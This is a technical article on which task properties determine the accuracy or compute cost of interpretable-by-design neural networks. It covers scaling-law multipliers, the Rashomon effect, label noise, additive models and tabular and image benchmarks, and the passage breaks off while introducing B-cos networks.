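# Which Task Properties Determine the Performance Cost of Making Neural Networks Transparent by Design

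## What is a structural transparency constraint, and how is its cost measured?

A structural transparency constraint is a restriction on a neural network's architecture or training, imposed so that the network's computation takes a form people can follow. A neural network turns an input into an answer by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. An engineer who reads the weights learns very little about why the network gave one answer and not another. In most research on this problem, researchers train the strongest model they can and then analyse it, for instance by changing parts of the input and watching the output, or by fitting a simpler model to its internal activity. A smaller body of work uses structural transparency constraints to change the network itself.

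In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey language models that are transparent by design and distinguish them from after-the-fact explanations by what they call causal necessity. A design counts as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them changes the answer. Explanations added after training don't guarantee this. An approximate model of a network can be wrong about it, and detecting a concept in the network's activity with a probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. A constrained network, however, has to do its task under the constraint. The performance cost is how much worse it does than an unconstrained network with the same data and compute.

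Reported costs vary widely. Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that their method needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models of similar ability. (Yutong Gao leads the survey.) *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report from the company Guide Labs, puts the cost of a layer of named concepts at a small fixed offset. Differences between tasks may explain some of this gap, but some of it comes from what the two groups built and how they measured cost.

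### Four families of constraint

Sparsity limits how many of a network's weights are nonzero (weight sparsity) or how many of its units are active on any one input (activation sparsity). In the sparsest models of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

Modularity divides the network into parts that work separately. A mixture of experts, for example, sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, and an observer can see which ones handled it.

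Disentanglement represents each underlying factor in the data separately, ideally in a single unit. The Backpack language model stores several fixed vectors for each word, which capture its different senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors.

A bottleneck requires the network to compute its prediction from a layer that people can read. A concept bottleneck model for birds, for example, first scores named attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those scores alone.

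Gao, Meng and colleagues list a fifth group, models whose formula is itself legible. The oldest of these, the generalised additive model of 1986, predicts with a sum of curves, one for each input. Their appendix also rates each design by what it costs to train, what it costs to run, and how its reported performance compares with that of an opaque model. A selection:

| Design | Family | Training cost | Running cost | Performance |
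|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Sparsity | Very high | Low | Lower |
| Mixture of experts with sparse experts | Modularity | Low | Low | Similar |
| Mixture of experts routed by task | Modularity | Low | Low | Higher |
| Backpack language model | Disentanglement | Medium | High | Lower |
| Concept bottleneck, strict | Bottleneck | Low | Low | Lower |
| Concept bottleneck with a side channel | Bottleneck | Low | Low | Similar |

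The ratings are coarse. They summarise results from different groups, tasks, model sizes and baselines, and the survey offers them as a reference, not a full evaluation. At least one looks wrong. The survey rates the compute needed to run weight-sparse transformers as "low", but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues apply their factor of 100 to 1,000 to running the models as well as training them. The rating perhaps makes sense if one counts only the nonzero weights. The two bottleneck rows deserve more attention because the same family's rating changes from "lower" to "similar" once the designer adds a side channel.

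### Three ways to report the cost

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the difference in test scores between the constrained and the unconstrained model. It measures something users want. But a three-point loss means something different on a test where good models score 95% than on one where they score 40%, and the gap doesn't measure what it would take to close it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) converts scores to compute for improvements made after training. When a smaller model with the improvement beats a larger one without it, the difference in their training compute gives an estimate, or at least a lower bound, of the increase in training compute that the improvement is equivalent to. Anyone studying a transparency constraint can instead look for a smaller unconstrained model that matches the constrained one.

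Language-model research more often uses loss, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next token (piece of text), measured in nats. The second measure is therefore the loss gap at equal compute, which is the constrained model's loss minus the unconstrained model's loss when both are trained with the same compute. The third is the compute multiplier at equal loss, which is how many times as much compute the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained model's loss.

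*LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how transformers encode word order, shows how researchers obtain a multiplier. They train each variant at several sizes, using the best amount of data for each size, and plot final loss against the logarithm of compute. They then join the points with straight lines and read off how much compute the baseline would need to reach the variant's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares training algorithms in the same way. Where neighbouring sizes are a factor of ten or more apart, the straight lines overstate the multiplier because the true curve lies below them. *LeRoPE* interpolates in the logarithm of compute to reduce this error.

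Loss gaps and multipliers are two views of one curve. Researchers commonly fit the best loss at each compute budget C with

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a).

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls E the irreducible loss, because it remains however much compute is spent, and calls the rest, K·C^(−a), the reducible loss. Suppose a constraint multiplies the reducible loss by a factor r at every budget. To match an unconstrained model trained with compute C₀, the constrained model needs a budget C that satisfies r·K·C^(−a) = K·C₀^(−a). Solving for C gives C = C₀·r^(1/a), so the compute multiplier is r^(1/a).

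Because a is small, 1/a is large, so even a modest rise in reducible loss produces a large multiplier. For a 5% rise (r = 1.05), the multiplier is 1.05^20, or about 2.7, at a = 0.05 and about 1.4 at a = 0.15.

The exponent matters a great deal, and published exponents differ partly because the fits assume different floors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* fits its two unconstrained families with no floor, treating the whole loss as reducible, and gets exponents of 0.060 and 0.053. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a study of training on repeated text, assumes a floor of 2.365 nats and gets 0.317. When there is a floor, a given percentage rise in total loss is a larger percentage rise in reducible loss. For a model with a total loss of 3.0 nats and a floor of 1.86, a 5% rise in total loss is 0.15 nats, or 13% of the reducible part. At a = 0.15, the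 multiplier is then about 2.3, instead of the 1.4 that a 5% rise in reducible loss would give. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two exponents disappears once the percentages refer to the same quantity.

The repetition study provides an example of the same effect. Repeated text raised loss by only 2 to 4% in its experiments, but for a model with 344 million parameters, the study estimates that a run without repetition would have reached the same loss with about two thirds of the compute, a multiplier of roughly 1.5.

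Even a small "fixed offset" in loss can correspond to a large increase in compute. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier account of the Guide Labs design, describe the cost as a fixed tax. On logarithmic axes, the loss curves with and without the concept layer are nearly parallel, with the concept layer's curve slightly higher. Parallel curves imply a constant multiplier, so the proportional cost does not grow with model size. But at an exponent of 0.06, a 1% higher loss corresponds to about 18% more compute, and a 5% higher loss to more than twice as much.

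The multiplier can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from any change in training as a function of scale, so a single multiplier describes the gain at only one reference budget. If the two curves have different slopes, a constraint that requires much more compute in small experiments may require little extra in large ones, or the reverse. If the constraint raises the floor E, for example because a bottleneck discards information the answer requires, then no amount of compute will bring the constrained model's loss below the new floor, and no finite multiplier exists there.

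### Equal transparency, and the bypass

A transparency constraint can usually be made stronger or weaker. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that increasing weight sparsity, by setting more of a fixed total number of parameters to zero, made models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this tradeoff. The performance cost of weight sparsity therefore has to be measured at a given degree of transparency, because a constraint can have no cost simply by being too weak to make the model more transparent.

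A fair comparison of performance costs would hold transparency equal, but no method measures transparency directly, so studies rely on a transparency proxy, a measurable stand-in. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections in the smallest sub-network that can still perform a simple task, and find about 16 times fewer in sparse models than in dense ones with the same loss. They call this count "only a proxy". Guide Labs measures, among other things, the share of each prediction that flows through its concept layer. No one has a way to convert one of these measures into the other. Gao, Meng and colleagues add that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, since a unit in a sparse network may still respond to several unrelated things.

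The two designs also differ in how much of the network they constrain. The sparse transformer restricts nearly every weight matrix, while the concept layer sits between the last hidden state and the output of an otherwise ordinary transformer. Comparing the thousandfold increase directly with the small offset is misleading because the two designs provide very different kinds of transparency.

A further complication is the bypass, which is any route by which information reaches the output without obeying the constraint. Some bypasses are deliberate. In a hybrid concept bottleneck, the predictor receives an unconstrained, unlabelled vector alongside the concept scores, and Gao, Meng and colleagues class such models as trading some structural fidelity for capability. Other bypasses arise in training. A concept score meant to represent "the wing is red" can also encode other information in its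 exact value, a problem known as leakage. Ismail and colleagues note that larger networks have more capacity to bypass a bottleneck, though their own concept layer did not degrade as the models grew, on the measures they tracked.

A small reported performance loss may therefore mean either that the constraint suits the task or that the network bypasses it. One way to tell is to remove the bypass and measure again, which Guide Labs did at the scale of a billion parameters. Its design includes a residual channel that carries whatever the concepts fail to capture. Removing the channel would send every prediction through the concept layer, but the model lost so much capability without it that the company kept the channel. The small offset was measured with the channel in place. In the company's Steerling-8B model, the residual still accounts for about 12% of the size of the output scores.

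A bypass of the constraint can itself be transparent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues exempted one dense table from the constraint in their sparse models. Anyone can read this table, which records how often each token follows another.

### Slow hardware and hard learning

Part of the thousandfold figure comes from how computer chips work. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, by the figures Gao, Rajaram and colleagues cite, those circuits deliver about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion, so it is often faster to multiply all the zeros anyway. Training adds more computation, because the network starts dense and is thinned out over the first half of training, and because the gradients stay dense throughout. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues argue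 in the same appendix that no chip could remove the disadvantage entirely, since wiring any unit to any other takes space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

The other part concerns learning. Many units in these sparse networks go dead during training and contribute nothing, and the training procedure searches poorly among the possible patterns of connections. Better methods might fix these faults, but a network of a given size would still be limited by what it can represent with so few connections.

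Only the learning part can depend on the task, because a chip multiplies zeros at the same speed whether the network is completing Python code or classifying birds. A multiplier that combines the learning and hardware parts will therefore understate how much tasks differ, and the way researchers count compute can make this worse. They usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, counting the zeros as parameters can raise the estimate by a factor of up to 1,000.

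### Three meanings of "factorisable"

Making a network transparent may reduce its performance only slightly when the task is factorisable, meaning that it can be split into parts. "Factorisable" covers three distinct properties, which require different constraints.

A task is additive if its answer is a sum of contributions from single inputs or small groups of inputs. The generalised additive model, F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, assumes this form, with one curve for each input. A task is separable if it divides into parts that can be done separately and exchange little information. Modules are designed for such tasks. Additive tasks are separable, since each contribution needs only its own inputs, but separable tasks need not be additive. For example, checking whether two files have the same checksum is separable because each checksum can be computed separately and the two parts need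 to share only one short number. The task is not additive, because each checksum depends on all the bytes of its file in combination and no byte makes a contribution of its own.

A task has independent factors when its underlying variables can take their values in any combination. Disentangled representations presuppose something like this. Independence is a property of the data, not of the answer, so a task can be additive without having independent factors, or the reverse. A formula for house prices may add one amount for floor area and another for the number of rooms, which makes the task additive, but the two factors are not independent because tiny houses do not have nine rooms. With coin tosses, every combination of heads and tails is possible, but whether the number of heads is even is not a sum of what each coin contributes, so a model with one curve per coin would do no better than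 guessing.

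## When can a constraint cost nothing?

A structural transparency constraint can leave performance unchanged, or even improve it, when training data are scarce or noisy. An unconstrained network can represent more good solutions than a constrained one, but also more bad solutions that happen to fit the training examples. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) formalize this in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* without defining interpretability. They assume only that people can judge whether each model in H, the set a learner may choose from, is readable for the task at hand. The readable models form a subset, H_I. Enforcing readability means picking the model with the lowest training error from H_I instead of from H.

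The error of the chosen model on new data has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training sample is limited. Shrinking the set can't lower the approximation error, because every model in H_I is also in H. It often lowers the estimation error, because fewer bad models remain that could fit the sample well by chance. The performance cost is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error, and it can be negative.

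If there are far more examples than H needs, estimation error is tiny with or without the constraint, so the constraint reduces performance only by raising approximation error. Approximation error doesn't rise if one of the best models is readable. With fewer examples, the fall in estimation error may offset part or all of the rise in approximation error, or even exceed it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and readability can occur, so researchers who report a trade-off and researchers who report none can both be right.

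### A worked example

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify an unconstrained model, so that H contains 2^1000 models, and 50 bits to specify a readable one. Suppose also that the best readable model is wrong on an extra 5% of cases. For any single model, the error on m random examples is unlikely to be far from the error on new data. A standard argument extends this to every model in a finite class at once: with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's two errors differ by more than sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2m). The estimation error is at most twice that, because the chosen model may look better than it is while the best model looks worse. The bound is therefore

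2·sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2m).

With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limits on error, measured from the best unconstrained model, are:

| Training examples | Unconstrained class | Constrained class |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 |

The constrained class has the better guarantee below about 327,000 examples and the worse one above that. These guarantees are upper bounds on error, not measured errors. Learners usually do much better than the worst case, so a real crossover could come far earlier.

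It also comes earlier if the task has an exact answer that some unconstrained model captures. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.95^m chance of fitting m examples perfectly, so a learner can soon discard it. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. For the class of 2^1000 models, it falls below 0.05 at about 14,000 examples, and from then on a readable class whose best member is wrong 5% of the time can't do as well. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that this change of rate can outweigh any benefit of the smaller class. Constraints that rule out the exact answer are therefore most likely to reduce accuracy on tasks with little randomness.

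### When the readable model is hard to find

A readable model may exist but take too long to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, each a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. Even if one such rule fits the data perfectly, so that the constraint adds no approximation error, no algorithm is likely to exist that can reliably find a good rule of this form in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Such an algorithm would require the complexity classes RP and NP to be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

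The learner can avoid the difficulty by giving up the readable form. Any three-alternative rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w" that must all hold. With n inputs there are (2n)³ candidate conditions, or 8 million when n is 100, and a simple algorithm can find which to keep. The resulting list may compute the same function, but few people would want to read it. This approach also needs more examples, according to a bound that grows with n³ instead of n.

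The dead units and poor search for connection patterns in weight-sparse transformers may be a practical version of this problem. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much smaller models. When they tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets, the ones that directly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

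### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as the models whose training error is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest in the class:

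{f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ},

where L̂ is training error and f̂ is the model that minimises it. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states the condition for a cost in the same terms: a constraint reduces accuracy by more than the tolerance only if none of the models it allows is in the set.

A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. In their simplest result, Semenova, Rudin and Parr assume that the simple models are a random sample from the complex class. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody picks readable models at random, so they also prove a more realistic theorem. It requires that similar models have similar losses and that every good complex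 model has a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. The theorem depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that the approximation error is small.

Their experiments are more informative. On 38 classification datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), they estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees, and compared five learning methods ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the ratio was largest, all five methods performed within about 5% of one another. This suggests that an analyst can run several standard methods as a quick test, and if their scores are close, a search for a readable model is probably worth the effort. But 5%, which was also the tolerance θ, is a generous definition of "close", because in many applications a five-point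 loss of accuracy is substantial.

### Noisy labels

Many datasets have large Rashomon sets, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the cause is often randomness in the labels. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that no court file records, such as whether the person finds a job. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

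Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue in four steps. First, noise increases the variance of a model's error. Second, higher variance makes training error a worse guide to error on new data. Third, an analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of that simpler class (a higher Rashomon ratio), so an even simpler good model probably exists. To test the third step, they added label noise to four real datasets and chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. The best depth fell as the noise rose. For the fourth, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratios fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more inputs.

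Noise also shrinks the penalty for using a readable model. If a fraction ρ of the labels flip at random, a model with true error e has a measured error of e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, models with true errors of 5% and 10% have measured errors of 23% and 26%, so a five-point gap becomes a three-point gap. The smaller gap is real if the outcome itself is random, since no model could predict those cases, but if clerks entered the wrong labels, the test understates how much worse the readable model is on the true answers.

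Semenova, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from theorems. They also count each prediction as either right or wrong, and do not know how fully their results extend to other loss functions, including the one used to train language models.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

The best-known claim that making a model readable need not make it less accurate comes from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which calls the necessary trade-off a "myth". The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. On such data, Rudin argues, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use, requires more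 than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin it predicts re-arrest no more accurately than three if-then rules based on age and past crimes.

Rudin's second argument is that interpretable models help people find and fix problems in the dataset, which the account of approximation and estimation error takes as given. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models in the end were sparse.

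Rudin later limited the claim to most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). An older finding by the statistician David Hand points the same way. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), he showed that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI datasets. Words like "similar" still need care, because the remaining gap of up to 10% may or may not matter.

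*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measures the lowest error achievable at each level of interpretability. It treats a model as something people read in steps, such as one coefficient or one branch of a tree at a time. In the simplest version, a model is less interpretable the more steps it takes to build. A richer version adds up the errors of all the intermediate models, so that each step has to make sense by itself. In the paper's example, a linear model predicts Californian schools' test scores from the share of pupils with subsidised lunches, with a mean squared error of 0.122. Four readable steps bring the error down to 0.097, against an optimum of 0.095. Those steps achieve most of the possible reduction, but the optimum is the best linear model, so the example doesn't show how the error compares with that of a black box.

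### Readable models on tabular benchmarks

Recent benchmarks measure that distance and show a moderate loss in performance on average. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 tabular datasets. The readable method it includes is the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model. It reports each method's improvability, which is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than that method's, averaged over datasets. The strongest version of the explainable boosting machine, which combines several tuned copies, had an improvability of 14.4%, compared with 6.4% for the top-ranked method, a neural network called RealMLP. By the benchmark's chess-style Elo ratings, RealMLP would beat the readable model on about 83% of datasets.

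The gap has probably widened since. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard for the same 51 datasets, and the top models are tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of other tables. The leader has an improvability of 4.4%. The figure for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that was ahead of the explainable boosting machine in 2025, has risen from 7.6% to 20.6% because the best competitors improved. The comparison is no longer at equal data and compute, but it suggests that an unconstrained model can reduce its estimation error by learning from other tables first, which removes some of the advantage of a small readable class.

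Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, for seven datasets, labelled here with the paper's abbreviations:

| Dataset | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gap to the better readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
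| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

On four of the seven datasets, the better readable model is within 0.04 of the best black box, roughly as Rudin's claim would suggest. It is far behind on GE, even though the best black box also scores lowest there, so a low score is not enough to predict a small gap. A task can be hard because its labels are random or because its pattern is complicated, and only randomness favours simple models. The gap also depends on the particular constraint. On CA, a decision tree nearly matches the best black box, but logistic regression does much worse.

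Some evidence suggests that dataset size helps predict whether a constraint will reduce performance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small. Billa and colleagues used traits such as sample size, linearity and class imbalance to predict how well readable models would perform. This worked for regression, where the answer is a number, but failed for classification. They compared readable models only with one another, so the regression result can help in choosing a readable model but doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring one.

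### Trillions of tokens

Little of this carries over to large language models. Developers train them on trillions of tokens and typically show them most of the text only once or a few times, so the models have relatively little opportunity to overfit. Restricting them to a smaller class therefore prevents little overfitting. The finite-class bound is too loose to check this, giving 0.42 for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters and a trillion tokens. It also assumes that examples are independent, and neighbouring words are not.

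Language models still improve with more text, so a constraint that matched the structure of language might help them learn from less. The weight-sparse transformers and the Guide Labs concept layer show no sign of this benefit, since both have higher loss than their unconstrained counterparts.

Text is noisy because several next words are often plausible, but more data reduces the effect of that noise. In the bound that Semenova, Chen and colleagues use, the main term depends on the variance divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data cancels a doubling of the variance. Some text is hardly noisy, such as the result of a sum or the closing bracket in a line of code. If noise is what makes constraints harmless, they should reduce performance relatively more on such text than on ordinary prose.

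Language models also fail to meet Rudin's condition of meaningful features. A column headed "age" means something before training starts, while a language model has to build its own features from tokens. Some language tasks do use small datasets, such as training a classifier on 2,000 labelled complaints, and a readable classifier may then perform as well as an unreadable one. But if its inputs come from a pretrained language model, only the last step is readable. In pretraining itself, a constraint can leave performance nearly unchanged only if the best constrained model is nearly as good as the best unconstrained one, which depends on the structure of the task.

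## How much of the answer depends on interactions between inputs?

An additive model with one curve per input can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If a garden adds more to the price of a house in a suburb than in a city centre, the model has to use one compromise value for both. The accuracy lost this way depends on how much of the answer comes from interactions, and an exact formula gives the loss when the inputs are independent.

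### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance, applied to a function) splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input, and interactions between pairs, triples and larger groups:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

With independent inputs, the constant f₀ is the average of f. The main effect fᵢ is the average of f over all the other inputs with xᵢ held fixed, minus f₀. The pair term fᵢⱼ is the average of f with both xᵢ and xⱼ held fixed, minus f₀ and the two main effects. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) makes the split unique by requiring each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. Otherwise, a pair term could include part of a main effect. If the inputs are independent, all the terms are uncorrelated with one another, and their variances add up to the variance of f.

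The error of any additive model g follows from this. The difference f − g consists of the gap between g and the true main effects, plus the interactions, which g leaves out. These are uncorrelated, so

mean squared error = E[(f₀ + Σ fᵢ − g)²] + variance of the interactions.

More data or better training can shrink the gap to zero but can't reduce the interaction variance, which is the approximation error from the additive constraint. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) states more generally that the error of the best approximation equals the total variance of the terms it omits.

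Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each main effect has variance 1 and the interaction has variance c². The best additive model is x₁ + x₂, which leaves a share c²/(2 + c²) of the variance unexplained. This share is one ninth at c = 0.5, one third at c = 1 and two thirds at c = 2. If y is x₁x₂ alone, which is exclusive-or in ±1 form, knowing one input leaves y equally likely to be +1 or −1. Both main effects are then zero, so the best additive model always predicts 0 and explains none of the variance.

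The formula is for squared error, and leaving out the interaction can do less harm in classification. At c = 1, y equals 3 when both inputs are +1 and −1 otherwise, so it is a logical "and". The additive model gives 2, 0, 0 and −2 for the four combinations, which is off by 1 each time. But a threshold at 1 still separates the "and" case from the other three, even though the model fails to explain a third of the variance in y.

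Correlated inputs change the result too. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) notes that without independence the terms become correlated and the variance no longer splits neatly among them. In the small example, if x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the lost share is c²(1 − ρ)/(2 + c²(1 − ρ)), so at c = 1 a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from a third to a fifth. If the two inputs always agree, their product is constant and nothing is lost. Additivity therefore depends partly on the data, and an additive model that does well on one dataset may do worse on another where the same inputs are less correlated.

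### Additive models on tables

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a synthetic task that can be used to check the formula: y = x₁² + log|x₂|·sin(πx₃/2), with three independent inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The total variance is 1.089, of which 0.5 comes from the interaction between x₂ and x₃, so no additive model can explain more than 54% of the variance. An explainable boosting machine restricted to one curve per input, trained and tested on 1,000 examples, explained 53%. Adding pair terms raised this to 97%.

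The paper also compares the two versions with XGBoost, a black-box boosted-tree model, on 24 real datasets. The table shows eight of them. For regression, it gives the typical error size in the dataset's own units, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | One curve per input | With pair terms | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | Accuracy | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
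| HELOC (credit) | Accuracy | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Churn (lost customers) | Accuracy | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Accuracy | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| California Housing | Error | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Airfoil (noise) | Error | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Bike Sharing | Error | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 |

Judging by the three models, predicting income, re-arrest or credit risk from these records is almost entirely additive. Bike rentals involve a strong interaction between the hour and the type of day. On working days rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. An additive model averages these patterns into a single curve for the hour. XGBoost's squared error on this dataset is 85% lower than the additive model's, and adding only pair terms to the additive model lowers its error by 70%.

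XGBoost clearly outperformed the purely additive model on 12 of the 14 regression datasets but only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. The threshold effect may explain part of this difference, and noisy labels probably explain some too.

Pair terms seem to be enough for most tabular datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model built from smooth curves and pairwise surfaces on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods for regression and 7th of 32 for both two-class and many-class problems. Using only single-input terms gave worse results on the datasets tried. Three-way terms required a lot of computation and brought no significant gain in early tests. One exception is another of the synthetic tasks, in which two inputs jointly decide which curve applies to a third. One curve per input explained 48% of the variance, and adding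 pair terms raised this only to 71%.

Additivity can also help when new data differ from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed regions from the middle of 22 regression datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed data. Their model's accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, on 18 of the 22 datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, so the count is more informative than the average.

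Pair terms reduce transparency, however. Each pairwise surface depends on two inputs, so a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per input, and no single plot shows an input's full effect. The 2026 CALM paper proposes a compromise in which each input has several curves and a simple rule, such as "working day", selects among them. In its user study, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly from these curves and 34% from pairwise surfaces, although everyone saw the curves first. The curves were less accurate than pair terms on 11 of the 24 datasets and more accurate on one.

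### Adding up patches of an image

A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what the image shows. An additive image model therefore has to work with larger groups. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) uses small square patches. It modifies a standard network, ResNet-50, so that each final feature depends on only one patch. The resulting BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores across the image. Pixels can interact freely within a patch, but distant patches can't interact, and a patch's position doesn't affect how its score is counted.

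In the ImageNet task, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A common measure, top-5 accuracy, counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. BagNet, which ignores how the parts of an image are arranged, reached 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image. That matched AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, BagNet reached 87.6%, within three points of the 90.1% scored by VGG-16, a widely used opaque network.

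The comparison with VGG-16 understates the loss in performance, because deeper networks were already more accurate than VGG-16. BagNets were also slower, processing about 155 images a second while an ordinary ResNet-50 processed 570. They are only partly transparent, since a reader can see exactly how much each patch contributed, but the network that scores the patches is as opaque as an ordinary one.

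Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks also add up local evidence. They masked patches of an image one at a time, then all together, and compared the sum of the separate changes in the class score with the joint change. The two are equal in an additive model. They were close in VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, so the network was nearly additive at those distances. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16 also kept a top-5 accuracy of 79.4% on images scrambled into textures that people found much harder to recognise.

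The highest-scoring patches help explain the result. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. Fingers are good evidence of a tench on ImageNet, so the additive constraint suits the benchmark, and no bypass is needed to explain the small loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that recognising a fish is an additive task, because a test set without anglers could require the model to relate fins, body and tail, and the same constraint might then reduce accuracy much more.

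### Exact sums that allow interactions

B-cos networks also explain each answer as a sum of contributions, but they aren't additive models. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, wᵀx. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length one, giving ŵ, and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

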